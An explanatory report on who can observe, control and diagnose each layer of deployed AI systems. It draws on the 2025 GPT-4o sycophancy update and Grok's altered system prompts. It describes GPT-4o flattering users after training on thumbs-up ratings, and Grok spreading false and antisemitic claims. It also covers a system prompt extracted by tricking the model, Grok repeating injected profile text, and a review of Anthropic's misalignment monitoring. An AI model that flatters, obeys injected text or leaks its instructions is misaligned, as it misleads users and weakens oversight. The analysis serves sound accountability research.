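# Who can see what in an AI supply chain: safety tuning, prompts, retrieval and orchestration, and what the gaps mean for finding causes and assigning responsibility

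## How a deployed AI system is assembled, and who sees which part

An AI supply chain is the set of organisations, models, data and services that together produce a working AI system. When a customer types a question into a company's chat window, the reply usually depends on software from several firms. One firm trained the language model that generates the text, another wrote the instructions and the connecting code, and the company itself supplied the documents from which the reply takes its facts. *Understanding accountability in algorithmic supply chains* (Cobbe, Veale and Singh, 2023) describes such systems as groups of organisations linked by flows of data, each keeping control of the component it supplies to the others. Each organisation also sees mainly its own component, so when a reply is wrong, the evidence about the cause is scattered among them, and often nobody holds all of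 it.

A model provider trains a model and offers it to others, and an integrator builds a product or service on somebody else's model. The deploying organisation is the business or public body that uses the product in its work or offers it to customers. Users type the questions. Affected persons may never use the system but still face the consequences of its output, like a tenant whose repair request the software marks as low priority. Outside auditors, such as researchers, regulators and hired testers, examine the system without having built or bought it. In *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention*, Hopkins, Klyman and colleagues (2025) divide the roles more finely, listing suppliers of computing infrastructure, data and specialised services separately, and note that one company may fill several roles.

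No complete list of the organisations in the AI supply chain exists. The largest attempt so far is *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (Cen, Gailmard and colleagues, 2026), which used automated searches of news articles, press releases and company blogs from November 2022 to October 2026. More than 13,000 documents yielded about 9,700 organisations, or 4,520 after the researchers dropped those that rarely appeared. The search started from 36 large model providers, so its coverage is thinner for organisations further from them, and public documents omit private deals. The map will therefore tend to miss links such as a contract between a small software firm and a local council.

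### One request, step by step

An imaginary broadband company has a customer-service assistant that it bought from a software firm, the integrator. The integrator rents a model from a model provider and does no training itself. It calls the model through an API, an interface that lets one company's program call another's over the network. A customer writes that her connection was down for four days and asks whether she gets money back.

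The only part of the process she controls is her message. Before anything else happens, the product may add her earlier messages or stored preferences, and she normally cannot see the combined result. *AI Safety Evaluations Need To Consider Cascading Effects* (Neumann and Singh, 2026) traces a user's prompt through levels of authority. Stored preferences are added automatically, and then the developer's instructions and the platform's rules can change how the prompt is handled.

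The bundle goes to the orchestration software, which selects the model, tool or search to run next and sets what input each receives. The integrator writes and runs this software. Cesarano and Monperrus (2026), in *The Grand Software Supply Chain of AI Systems*, place several things at this level that a customer would be unlikely to ask about: the templates that frame the customer's words, the rules that pick a model for each request, and settings such as temperature, which controls how random the model's word choice is.

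The next part is the system prompt, a set of instructions that precedes the user's message and that the user usually cannot read. The integrator writes most of it, including instructions to stay polite, discuss only broadband and hand bereavement cases to a person. The broadband company may fill in a few fields, and the model provider may add a further layer above both.

The assistant gets this company's refund rules through retrieval, since none of the parts described so far contain them. Beforehand, software splits the company's policy documents, called the corpus, into short passages. An embedding model then turns each passage into a vector, a list of numbers, so that passages with similar meanings get similar lists. When a customer asks a question, the software converts it in the same way, finds the passages with the nearest vectors and pastes them into the model's input. The broadband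 company controls what the documents say, and the integrator, or a search supplier it hires, controls how the software splits, indexes and ranks them. If the integrator switches to a new embedding model and forgets to rebuild the index, the search still returns passages, but less relevant ones, and Cesarano and Monperrus point out that no obvious error appears.

Now the model drafts an answer. The model provider shaped it in a long main training run and then in safety tuning, further training that settles what the model does, refuses and prefers. Safety tuning often uses data in which people ranked one answer above another. All this training produces the weights, a very large file of learned numbers. Nobody can tell from those numbers how the model will treat a question about refunds. Cesarano and Monperrus distinguish trained objects like these from prompts, scripts and configuration files,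 whose effects a person can work out by reading them.

The weights also need hardware and software to run on. The provider usually operates this serving layer, often on machines owned by a cloud company. Decisions at this layer can change the output while the weights stay the same. Engineers may quantise the weights, for example, storing them at lower numerical precision to save memory and time but losing some accuracy on tasks that need exact arithmetic. The quantised copy often keeps the original's name. Some integrators also route their traffic through a gateway, a program that sends each request to one of several model providers, and the gateway's operator then sees part of the system too.

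Whether the customer qualifies for a refund depends on how long the fault lasted, so the model makes a tool call, a structured request to look up her line in the outage records. The integrator's code turns this into an API call, and the broadband company, or a contractor that runs its network database, controls what comes back. *S3C2 Summit 2025-09* (2026), a record of an industry meeting on software supply chains, describes practitioners' worries about connectors that use MCP (the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for plugging tools and data into AI systems). They said that tools that pull in internal code and documents extend the supply chain in ways that are hard to see and manage.

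Output filters check the reply before it is sent. They can block a draft, rewrite it or trigger another attempt, so the assistant may behave differently from the model alone. The integrator normally sets these filters, though the provider may also run its own behind the API. The customer then reads that she will receive a credit of £32 within ten days. The provider has a record of the calls that reached its model. The integrator has a trace, a step-by-step record of inputs, outputs and tool calls, if it chose to keep one. The broadband company probably has the transcript.

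### Who sees what

| Part | Model provider | Integrator | Deploying organisation | User | Outside auditor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety tuning | Sees | Does not see | Does not see | Does not see | Does not see |
| System prompts | Sees in part | Sees in part | Sees in part | Does not see | Does not see |
| Corpus | Sees in part | Sees | Sees | Does not see | Does not see |
| Orchestration | Sees in part | Sees | Does not see | Does not see | Does not see |
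| Serving | Sees | Does not see | Does not see | Does not see | Does not see |
| Logs of use | Sees in part | Sees | Sees in part | Sees in part | Sees in part |

The marks describe a common arrangement in which the provider hosts the model itself, the integrator has not tuned it further, and the auditor has no agreement with anybody. A party sees a part if it can open that part or its records. Reading published descriptions or watching the replies does not count, since otherwise every customer would see the safety tuning. The provider has a partial view of the prompts and the corpus because the text of each request, including retrieved passages, passes through its servers, while documents that the search did not pick stay elsewhere. Of the logs, the user can see her own conversation, and the auditor can see only the test conversations it ran.

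Contracts change who can see what. If the provider agrees to keep no copies of requests, it can see almost nothing in the logs. If the broadband company negotiates access to the integrator's traces, it can see much more. An auditor with a signed agreement may see more than the integrator does. Much of this depends on bargaining power. Cobbe and colleagues describe providers offering standard-form contracts, at least to smaller clients, and reserving the right to change or withdraw the service. Hopkins and colleagues note that large enterprise customers can have real influence over their suppliers. When one company trains the model, writes the product and runs it for the public, it fills three roles at once, and any remaining gaps are between its own departments.

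The best direct evidence on what a deploying organisation can see comes from American local government. In *Disclosure or Marketing?*, Kuehnert, Johnson and colleagues (2026) interviewed 19 people from vendors and public agencies and studied 39 copies of a form on which vendors describe their AI products to government buyers. On 22 of the forms, vendors gave little or no information about training data, and on 21 they reported no performance results. Vendors who had built on models such as GPT-4 said they could not report what the model's maker had never told them. Vendors also regarded their own prompts and tuning methods as what set them apart from competitors, and preferred to keep them off a document that a rival could obtain through a public-records request. Because the forms are voluntary and mostly public, a buyer who asks in private may well learn more than a vendor was willing to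 publish, as some interviewees described.

A cell marked "sees" means that a party has access to a component, but the party may not have read or understood it. Cesarano and Monperrus assembled a reference set of 48 open-source projects of the sort that companies use to build AI systems. Those projects depend on 11,508 further packages, and together they contain about 392 million lines of code. For every line that an operator chose, the dependencies added nearly four more. An integrator may read any of this code but in practice will read very little of it. *LLMs in the Real World* (2026), a study of language models in emergency settings, found gaps in knowledge at nearly every level of adoption. Firms that sell a product do not necessarily know how it works, and developers who can call a model's API have not necessarily studied the technology behind it.

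### Observing, controlling, finding the cause, being responsible

The table covers only who can observe what, and readers can easily mistake that for evidence of who is to blame. Four concepts need to be distinguished, and the refund question gives an example of each.

A party can observe a component if it can read the component or its records. The provider can in principle read the integrator's system prompt, because the provider's servers receive it with every request, but the provider has no control over the wording.

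Controlling a component means being able to change it. The broadband company can rewrite its refund policy tonight and change tomorrow's answers, but it may not be able to look up which passages the search chose for a particular customer.

Failure attribution means identifying the component or step that produced a failure. A party that can see and control everything relevant may still be unable to do this. Cesarano and Monperrus give the example of a retrieval system whose answers get worse during two weeks in which three things changed: an update to the embedding model led to a new index, somebody tightened a filter, and somebody edited the system prompt. The dashboards look healthy because they measure speed and error rates, and the system raises no error when it returns a plausible but poorer answer, which engineers call a silent failure. The team knows about all three changes, but it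 has no record of which versions produced each answer and no measure of how good the answers were before. Cesarano and Monperrus report that mainstream serving software provides neither.

Responsibility concerns who ought to answer for an outcome by explaining it, repairing it or paying for it. Suppose the £32 credit was a mistake. The customer can reasonably expect the broadband company to deal with her, even if nobody ever finds out whether the search, the model or a filter went wrong. Responsibility is also broader than legal liability, which mainly concerns who must compensate whom. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* warns that people often confuse the two. On the legal scholarship site Jotwell, a reviewer of Cobbe and colleagues stresses that it may be impossible to identify which entity, or even which combination of entities, caused a given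 output. The reviewer lists older legal devices, such as joint-and-several liability and enterprise liability, as still useful models.

### Many hands, the accountability horizon and the cascade

Thompson (2014), in *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials*, first published in 1980, described the same difficulty in government and called it the problem of many hands. So many officials contribute in so many ways to the decisions of a modern state that it is hard to hold any one of them morally responsible. The usual responses blame the hierarchy or the group as a whole, and Thompson thought that both distort the notion of responsibility. He preferred to ask what each person had caused and had done willingly. Asking what each person caused assumes that somebody can trace who contributed what.

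In the 1990s, the philosopher of technology Helen Nissenbaum applied the problem to computing. *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (Cooper, Moss, Laufer and colleagues, 2022), which she co-wrote, extends her argument to machine learning. In companies that produce software, no one person is responsible for all the development decisions. Scattered groups of engineers write separate modules, which depend in turn on software from other firms. These layers can operate at the same time, and each makes the source of a fault harder to find.

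Cobbe and colleagues think this picture is also out of date, because it assumes a vendor who gathers the pieces into a finished product and ships it. With cloud services, each piece stays with its maker. The provider keeps running the model, and can keep changing it, while thousands of other firms' products depend on it. This creates what Cobbe and colleagues call the accountability horizon, "the point beyond which an actor cannot 'see'". Its position depends on the actor and on the chain. An actor generally knows whom it deals with directly, perhaps also whom those parties deal with, and may know nothing further out. The broadband company knows the software firm and perhaps the name of the model, but not the contractors who labelled the training data. The provider knows the software firm as an account holder, may never have heard of the broadband company, and doesn't know who the customer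 is.

Limited visibility first makes risk assessment harder. Assessing a system's risks requires knowing both how the model was developed and where people will use it, and Cobbe and colleagues argue that in many cases no actor knows enough about both. The chain may also differ from one run to the next. In their example, a service that detects a face in a video may pass the image to a second company's recognition service, and the result may trigger a third system that raises an alert. If the first service detects no face, the other two do not run. Their paper offers analysis and examples but does not measure how many steps real firms can see. The interviews by Kuehnert and colleagues are consistent with its analysis where vendors are concerned.

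Neumann and Singh use the term "cascade" for the way components pass inputs and outputs to one another and their effects accumulate. Their example is a workplace mental-health chatbot. An employee types that he feels overwhelmed. A database supplies his recent messages about deadlines and late nights, an outside service classifies the combination as a crisis, the company's server passes along a crisis plan, and an open-weight model writes a therapeutic reply to match. The employee's passing complaint ends up as a formal report, even though each component may have done roughly what its maker intended.

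Neumann and Singh separate two views of a cascade. The component view covers what each part did to the input, the model's behaviour or the output. Retrieval adds information, a system prompt or safety tuning changes how the model handles it, stored preferences add details about the individual user, filters remove content, and formatting rules alter the presentation. The stakeholder view covers who could see or change each part, and therefore who might have to repair the damage. Components and stakeholders do not correspond one to one. A single system prompt can have three authors, while the integrator alone may control the search, the orchestration and the filters. Even the list of components depends on who is looking. A content-moderation service is one component to the developer who calls it, but a collection of models, filters and review queues to its maker.

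Auditors who test a model on its own miss how the surrounding parts affect it, while those who test the finished product may detect a failure without finding its cause. Neumann and Singh therefore want audits to examine the interactions between parts as well, but they propose this as a research programme and give no worked audit to show how much it would find. They concede that some parts remain separable and that an auditor can check those individually, and they leave open the empirical question of how often the interactions matter more than a single faulty part.

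### What open weights reveal

Some model providers publish their models' weights, so anyone can download and run the models. An auditor can then examine the weights directly, see the probability the model gives to each possible next word, and repeat a test as often as necessary on a fixed copy. But a product built on an open-weight model is not necessarily an open system, because its prompts, retrieval and orchestration may still be hidden.

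But the file holds only the model. The integrator's system prompt, the broadband company's policy documents, the orchestration code and the filters all sit on other companies' servers, and publishing the weights does not expose them. Neumann and Singh make this point about the software that firms wrap around open models. The missing parts matter for diagnosis because a model's answer depends on its whole input. An auditor with the weights could check whether the model tends to promise a £32 credit when given a certain prompt and passages. But the auditor does not know which prompt and passages the model received, and the customer's question is only a small part of the input.

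Open weights also leave part of the model's own history hidden. Cesarano and Monperrus explain that two training runs with the same procedure on the same machines produce different weights, so no outsider can repeat the training and compare the results. A matching checksum, a short code computed from the file, proves that the file is the one the provider released, but not how the provider made it. The auditor also can't be sure that the integrator serves that exact file, because a quantised version may carry the same name.

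Even when a model runs on a user's own device, outsiders may be unable to check the vendor's claims about it. *Confidently Wrong, Silently So* (2026) examines an on-device language model that outside developers can build into their apps. The vendor based its claims about capability and safety on a version with a private adapter, a small set of extra weights trained for a particular task. Outsiders could not check those claims without the adapter, and the claims do not carry over to the general base model, which was the only version developers could ship. The study found a partial remedy that requires no access to the model's internals, a wrapper that tests whether the model's answers are consistent and withholds those that are not. This lets a developer catch many wrong answers, but it requires extra computation and does not show why they were wrong.

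## Safety tuning: the GPT-4o update that flattered users, April 2025

In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model it had introduced in ChatGPT the previous May. The updated model praised almost anything people told it, and social media filled with examples of terrible ideas that it had called genius, according to One Useful Thing's *Personality and Persuasion*. ChatGPT users had neither the weights nor a fixed copy of the model to test. OpenAI had trained the model, written the system prompt and run the product, so it did not depend on a supplier for evidence, but it still missed the fault before releasing the update. A well-informed outsider at first blamed the wrong component.

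Nearly everything known about the cause comes from two OpenAI posts. The first, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* (29 April 2025), is short and attributes the sycophancy, meaning pleasing the user at the expense of honesty, to too much focus on short-term feedback. The second, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2 May 2025), describes the training, the tests and the decision to launch. OpenAI's admissions are believable because it had little to gain from inventing mistakes, but nobody outside the company can check what it left out.

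### What changed in training

OpenAI calls safety tuning post-training. The model first trains on a broad set of good answers written by people or existing models. Then, in reinforcement learning, the model answers a prompt, OpenAI rates the answer with a set of reward signals, and an update to the weights makes highly rated answers more likely. Each signal scores one quality, and OpenAI lists correctness, helpfulness, safety, agreement with its published rules and whether users like the answer. The result depends on which signals OpenAI includes and how much each one counts.

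The April update added a reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in ChatGPT. It also included changes meant to make better use of fresher data and of memory, the details that ChatGPT keeps about a user between conversations. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

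Suppose the overall score is a weighted average of the primary signal and users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The numbers here are invented, since OpenAI gave no weights in either post. A candid answer scores 0.9 on the primary signal and 0.4 with users, while a flattering answer scores 0.6 and 0.9. If user ratings count for 10% of the total, the candid answer scores higher overall, 0.85 to 0.63. If they count for 40%, the flattering answer scores higher, 0.72 to 0.70, and training starts to push the model towards flattery. The two answers tie at 37.5%. A modest change in the weighting can therefore be enough to push the model towards flattery, even if nobody at the company wants that.

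User feedback, such as thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, can also favour more agreeable answers, as OpenAI acknowledged. The newsletter Interconnects suggested that sycophancy probably results when the same person writes the prompt and judges the answer, as ChatGPT's users do.

OpenAI did not attribute the sycophancy to any one change. It wrote that each change "may have played a part", and that memory made the effects worse in some cases, though it had no evidence that memory increased sycophancy broadly. To separate the effects, it would have had to train versions of the model with different changes left out and compare them. Three changes allow eight combinations, and the update contained more than three. Neither post reports such a comparison. Failure attribution was therefore weak even though OpenAI could observe and control everything.

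### Why the update shipped

The update passed every part of OpenAI's pre-launch review. Offline evaluations, which run a model on prepared sets of questions, generally looked good. The safety evaluations that could block a launch dealt mostly with harm by malicious users rather than flattery of ordinary ones. OpenAI was researching related subjects such as emotional reliance, but its launch process had no test for sycophancy.

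OpenAI then ran an A/B test, giving the new model to a small number of users and comparing their reactions with everyone else's. These users seemed to like it. That was weaker evidence than it looked, because the measures in OpenAI's A/B tests include thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and the company had just trained the model partly on those ratings, so it would tend to score well on them. The test also couldn't show whether the answers were good for users, and a short test would miss harm that builds up over weeks of conversation.

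The only warning came from experienced OpenAI staff who talk to each new model in what the company informally calls a "vibe check". Some of these testers reported that the behaviour felt slightly off, but they did not explicitly flag sycophancy, and some were more worried about the change in tone and style. OpenAI weighed these concerns against good measurements and launched because of the positive signals from users. It later called this the wrong decision and promised to let concerns about behaviour block future launches, even when the measurements look good.

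Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, told Fortune (2025) it was concerning that the company had deployed a model with goals so clearly different from the ones it wanted. His criticism fits OpenAI's own account. The update may have amplified an existing tendency, since One Useful Thing found that GPT-4o was much more flattering than o3, another OpenAI model, before the change. If so, the rollback restored a milder form of the problem.

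### A prompt change, then a rollback

OpenAI began rolling out the update on Thursday 24 April and finished on Friday 25 April, the date it usually gives for the update. It watched early use over the next two days and had concluded by Sunday that the model was not behaving as intended. Late that night it edited ChatGPT's system prompt to reduce the flattery. On Monday 28 April it began restoring the previous version of the model, which took around 24 hours because it wanted to keep the service stable and avoid new faults. It changed the prompt first because editing text is much quicker than replacing the model's weights on a large fleet of servers.

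That order misled people outside OpenAI. The software developer Simon Willison (2025) quoted Aidan McLaughlin of OpenAI, who wrote that the company had "originally launched with a system message that had unintended behavior effects" and had found an antidote. Willison asked whether anyone had captured the prompts from before and after, and someone had, by tricking the model into revealing them. The old prompt included an instruction to "try to match the user's vibe", and the new one included an instruction to avoid sycophantic flattery. Willison published the comparison and described the old prompt as the cause of the trouble.

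He later added a correction saying that OpenAI had confirmed the phrase was not the cause, and that other observers reported it had been in the prompt long before the flattery became noticeable. The prompt edit was a stopgap while the company withdrew the new weights. The newsletter Interconnects also listed both new weights and a system prompt change among the basic facts of the release.

Willison's mistake was reasonable, because he had an insider's statement, the text of both prompts and a visible improvement after the edit. But an instruction to avoid flattery can suppress it whether the flattery came from an earlier instruction or from training, so the improvement did not identify the source. Finding the source would have required sending the same messages to all four combinations of old and new weights with old and new prompts, which only OpenAI could do. Memory made the source even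 harder to find, because two users could send identical messages and get different answers.

In late April 2025 the three groups could observe the following:

| | OpenAI | Developers using the API | ChatGPT users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward signals and their weighting | Yes | No | No |
| Results of tests before launch | Yes | No | No |
| ChatGPT's system prompt | Yes | Only from leaks | Only from leaks |
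| Which weights gave an answer | Yes | For their own requests, if they chose a fixed version | No, old and new were both "GPT-4o" |
| The model's behaviour | Combined data from many users | Answers to their own tests | Their own conversations |

Developers using the API had fewer components to consider than ChatGPT users, because they wrote their own system prompts and their requests did not pass through ChatGPT's prompt or memory. But they could not inspect ChatGPT by testing the API, since the two might have been running different weights. Both of OpenAI's posts concern the update in ChatGPT.

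### Fixed versions and moving names

A provider can offer a model under a fixed name or a moving one. A fixed name identifies a snapshot, which is one particular set of weights, and often includes a date. Choosing a snapshot is called pinning. A moving name, or alias, points to whichever version the provider currently prefers. OpenAI's API at the time offered dated snapshots such as gpt-4o-2024-08-06, and also the alias chatgpt-4o-latest, which followed the model in ChatGPT. If an integrator uses an alias, the model can change overnight while the integrator's code stays the same.

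For the broadband company's assistant, the choice between a pinned version and a moving name determines what an investigation can find. Suppose the refund answers get worse on a Tuesday. If the integrator pinned the model, it can rerun Monday's questions on the same version. If the answers are still good, it can look for the cause in the prompt, the documents or the tools. If the integrator used a moving name, its trace may record the same name for both days, and it may no longer have access to Monday's model. The broadband company usually does not know which kind of name the integrator chose.

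An integrator that pins a model version goes without improvements, including fixes for faults like this one, until it tests and adopts a newer version, and providers eventually retire old versions. Pinning also does not prevent changes to the servers or the product software around the model, which caused two declines in the quality of Anthropic's Claude in 2025 and 2026.

ChatGPT's users had no dated version to go back to. OpenAI expected the update to be subtle, so it did not proactively announce it, and it later admitted that its release notes said too little about what had changed. In *Sycophancy in GPT-4o (the ChatGPT version)*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, one user asked when people would get "an actual understanding of the day-to-day difference in the model". OpenAI has since promised to announce even subtle updates and to explain their known limitations. A fuller notice could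 have told users to look for a change in the weights, which might have spared Willison his detour, but he still could not have compared the two versions himself.

### Stated aims and trained behaviour

The Model Spec, OpenAI's public description of how its models should behave, explicitly discouraged sycophancy at the time of the update. Anyone relying on it to predict ChatGPT's behaviour that weekend would have expected the opposite of what happened. OpenAI wrote in its second post that stating its goals "isn't enough on its own" and that good evaluations must back them up.

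Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, publishes a similar document called a constitution. The January 2026 version explains the reasons behind the behaviour that Anthropic wants. Anthropic also uses the text in training, so it influences the model more directly than a policy page does. But Anthropic acknowledges there that its training methods are imperfect and that a model may not turn out as described. The constitution also covers only general-access models, so a customer with a specialised model cannot assume that it applies.

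These documents are still useful for assigning responsibility. The Model Spec let outsiders say that the model had departed from OpenAI's own standard. Without it, the company could have described the flattery as a matter of taste. The documents also help to distinguish bad behavior that the developer asked for, which is remedied by changing the aim, from bad behavior caused by faulty training.

Evidence about the trained model comes mainly from system cards, in which providers report safety tests when they launch a model. OpenAI said in May 2025 that it published these for big launches, but it had expected the GPT-4o update to be fairly subtle. A system card also covers only what the provider decided to test, and one based on OpenAI's launch tests of April 2025 would have contained no score for sycophancy.

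Anthropic has warned that calling a model safer than its predecessor means that it "scored better on a set of evals someone built" (Ryan, *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading*). Results can change with small design choices, such as using multiple-choice or open-ended questions. A model that refuses every question about suicide might get an excellent score on a test that counts refusals, while failing people who need help. Anthropic recommends that developers document their test settings so that others can reproduce the results. Outsiders can do that only if they also have access to the same version of the model.

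The Foundation Model Transparency Index, compiled by researchers at Stanford and other universities, compares how much companies disclose. The December 2025 edition scored 13 companies on 100 yes-or-no indicators covering how a model is made, the model itself and what happens after release. The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to 40, partly because the researchers had changed some indicators and added companies. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney each scored 14. Companies disclosed least about training data, computing power, and how people use the models and with what effect. The index awards points for disclosure without showing that a model behaves accordingly, so OpenAI could have earned points for publishing the Model Spec on the same weekend that its model was not following it.

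### A reviewer who saw more than the public

METR, a Berkeley nonprofit that evaluates AI models, had access to material the public cannot see for its work on Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026). In that August 2026 document, the company argued that its models posed little risk of catastrophe. It claimed, among other things, that the specific training processes were "somewhat unlikely" to have produced severe, unnoticed misalignment, in which a model pursues aims its developer did not intend. Few outsiders can judge this claim because it depends on the details of training. The public version also had passages removed.

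Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* for METR, working from Anthropic's internal version of the report. Their best guess in October was that Anthropic was right about the overall risk as of July 2026, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, and less because of the safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Examples missing from the public version led them to think that Anthropic's monitoring of its models was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Even a careful reader of the published report would therefore probably have trusted the monitoring too much.

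Jurkovic and colleagues relied solely on Anthropic's internal report for their review, so they saw the examples Anthropic had chosen to include but not the records behind them. Anthropic also had the right to veto publication or redact any part of the review. It redacted nothing, and METR made only minor changes after Anthropic's comments, none of which altered its conclusions.

In November METR published further work, this time on how far AI was speeding up AI research. METR had much wider access, including interviews with Anthropic's researchers and benchmark scores for unreleased models. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), it again agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

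METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) records that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, so the reviewer's greater access did not extend to everyone else. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that this made METR's work harder to check. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he said the details were commercially sensitive and could also show other developers how to go faster, which would make the risks worse.

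McCandlish's second reason is serious, because a method for speeding up AI research could not be taken back once published. But both reasons support the same redactions, so an outsider who hasn't seen the evidence cannot tell how much each one influenced the decision. METR partly addressed this by publishing a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Readers of the assessment can at least see which kinds of evidence are missing, which ChatGPT's users could not do in April 2025.

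## System prompts: Grok's altered instructions and an experiment on layered prompts

The fault in OpenAI's April update was in the model's weights, though an outsider mistakenly blamed the system prompt. About three weeks later Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, misbehaved in public, and xAI itself blamed the system prompt. Grok replies to people who mention it in posts on X, formerly Twitter. xAI had merged with X in March 2025, so one company trained the model, wrote its instructions and owned the platform where the replies appeared. Outsiders could see the replies but still had to rely on xAI's account for almost everything else.

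### Grok's off-topic replies, May 2025

For several hours on Wednesday 14 May 2025, Grok responded to unrelated questions by bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa, the false claim that white farmers there are the targets of a campaign of racial killing. 404 Media's *Why Did Grok Start Talking About ‘White Genocide’?* (2025) describes a baseball podcast that asked for a player's statistics and got them, followed by a monologue about attacks on white farmers. Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* mentions questions about a wrestling match and about how often HBO had renamed its streaming service.

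People could notice the change without technical skill. Aric Toler, a New York Times reporter, documented the pattern first, and CNBC and Gizmodo confirmed it independently, according to The Decoder's *xAI reverses Grok's prompt changes after racist responses* (2025). An instruction that slanted only Grok's answers to questions about South Africa would have been much harder to catch, because each answer would have been on topic.

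When asked for an explanation, Grok told CNBC that nobody had programmed it to promote the claim, but told others that its instructions required it to treat the claim as real. A version of those instructions that came from Grok itself circulated online. *xAI blames unnamed unauthorized employee for chatbot introducing white genocide into conversations* warned readers not to rely on it, since language models often make things up. A model can copy out its system prompt accurately, because the prompt is part of its input, but it can also invent one, and a reader without another copy cannot tell which it has done.

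xAI gave its explanation on 16 May. At about 3:15 in the morning, Pacific time, on 14 May, somebody had made an "unauthorized modification" to the prompt of the Grok bot on X, directing it to give a particular response on a political topic. xAI had since restored the earlier version. It promised to publish Grok's system prompts on GitHub, a site where developers share code along with its history of changes. It also promised new checks to stop employees from changing the prompt without review, and a team on duty around the clock to catch bad answers that automated systems missed.

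xAI's explanation did not include the wording of the edit or name the person who made it. heise's *Manipulation of the system prompt* pointed out that it also did not explain how somebody could get such access and go unnoticed at first. On 15 May Grok had cast doubt on the figure of six million Jews murdered in the Holocaust. The circulating version of the prompt included an instruction to be sceptical of mainstream narratives, so The Decoder thought the same edit might explain both episodes. As of 19 May xAI had not clarified whether it did. X's owner also appeared to be removing the main public evidence by deleting the off-topic replies.

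xAI had used a similar explanation in February 2025. Grok had then briefly ignored sources accusing Musk and Donald Trump of spreading misinformation, and xAI blamed an employee who had changed the prompt without approval.

### What a published prompt shows

xAI's GitHub repository proves that the company released a certain text on a certain date. It does not prove that Grok was running on that text. A user can get some way towards checking by persuading Grok to print its instructions and comparing the two, and xAI made this fairly easy. Its co-founder Igor Babuschkin wrote, in a post he later deleted, that the company did not protect its prompts because users should be able to see them. A match is good evidence about one conversation at one moment. An edit that lasts a few hours can come and go between checks.

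Publishing the system prompt would probably not have revealed the May edit in time either. Whoever made the edit bypassed xAI's review process and would have had no reason to update the public copy. The versions xAI released afterwards contained mostly technical instructions, and heise found no sign in them of any influence on content. This is unsurprising, because xAI had already restored the old prompt.

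The February episode exposed a different limit. xAI removed the instruction that shielded Musk and Trump, but Grok's answers to the same questions stayed softer than before. The Decoder suggested that xAI might also be using other controls, such as further training or adjusting the probabilities of the model's words. When somebody asked for more openness about such controls, Babuschkin replied "Good point". The softer answers do not prove that xAI had a hidden control, since an ordinary model update could have the same effect. But nobody outside xAI could check, even with the published prompt.

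Even an accurate public copy of Grok's system prompt does not show everything the model reads. In December 2024 the security researcher Johann Rehberger reported that the prompt began with the user's name, handle and location. Grok also reads posts and profiles from X while it answers. In August 2026 users put false accusations against Musk and calls for his assassination in their own profiles, then asked Grok to repeat the profile text, and it did. The published prompt would not have contained that text, because it came from the users. IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk's Grok Blames 'Prompt-Injection Glitch' After Falsely Accusing Creator* found no formal statement from the company, only an explanation from Grok.

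### July 2025: the instructions that were not in the repository

A second episode began on 8 July 2025, within two months of xAI's promise. Grok posted antisemitic replies, praised Hitler and at one point called itself "MechaHitler". xAI paused the replies that evening. The next day Musk wrote that Grok had been too compliant with users' prompts.

Simon Willison, who had blamed the wrong component in the GPT-4o affair, could read an official prompt this time. On 10 July his best guess was that two of its instructions were to blame. One told Grok to assume that viewpoints from the media were biased, and the other told it to "not shy away from making claims which are politically incorrect". Two days later he added that xAI had blamed different lines, which did not appear in the published prompts or anywhere in their history. He wrote in *Grok 4 Heavy won't reveal its system prompt* that xAI's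 manual process for updating the repository was clearly inadequate and that it should update automatically whenever a new prompt goes live.

Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) gives xAI's account. At about 11 pm Pacific time on 7 July, an update to "an upstream code path" brought old instructions back into Grok's input. The update stayed live for 16 hours. The fault therefore began in the orchestration software, which chose the instructions. To find the lines responsible, xAI ran ablations, removing parts of the instructions and checking whether the bad behaviour stopped. It blamed three lines, which described Grok as "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct", told it to reflect the tone of the post it was answering, and told it to reply like a human and keep things engaging. Together they led Grok to echo extremist posts in the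 same thread.

This explained the failure better than OpenAI's account in May, which listed several changes that might have contributed. But outsiders could not repeat the test, because they had neither the old instructions nor the code that inserted them. The software developer Ian Bicking, whom Willison quoted, objected that a small change of prompt cannot push other companies' models into such behaviour. If he is right, Grok's safety tuning was also a cause. xAI's ablations could not settle that, because they changed the instructions but not the model.

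Publishing the prompts did help a few days later. Users had noticed that Grok 4, a new model, sometimes searched X for Musk's opinions before answering a controversial question. xAI said the model reasoned that it had no opinion of its own and so looked for its maker's. On 15 July the company pointed to its prompt changes on GitHub, which included a new line telling Grok to rely on independent analysis and not on the stated beliefs of Musk or xAI. Outsiders could read the exact change and test whether it worked.

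The public record has since become less useful. In November 2025, *Indicator System Prompt Transparency* (2025), from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, still credited xAI with regularly releasing the full prompts for its Grok products. But in September 2026, xAI's GitHub page showed that the prompt repository had last been updated on 18 November 2025, although the company had updated several others that August and September. It is hard to believe that xAI left the prompts unchanged for ten months in a product that changes so often. The company did release the full code of its coding tool, Grok Build, including the prompts, in July 2026, a day after a backlash over the tool uploading users' files to xAI's storage. But the release did not include earlier versions, so Willison could read the current instructions but not their history.

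### How instructions stack

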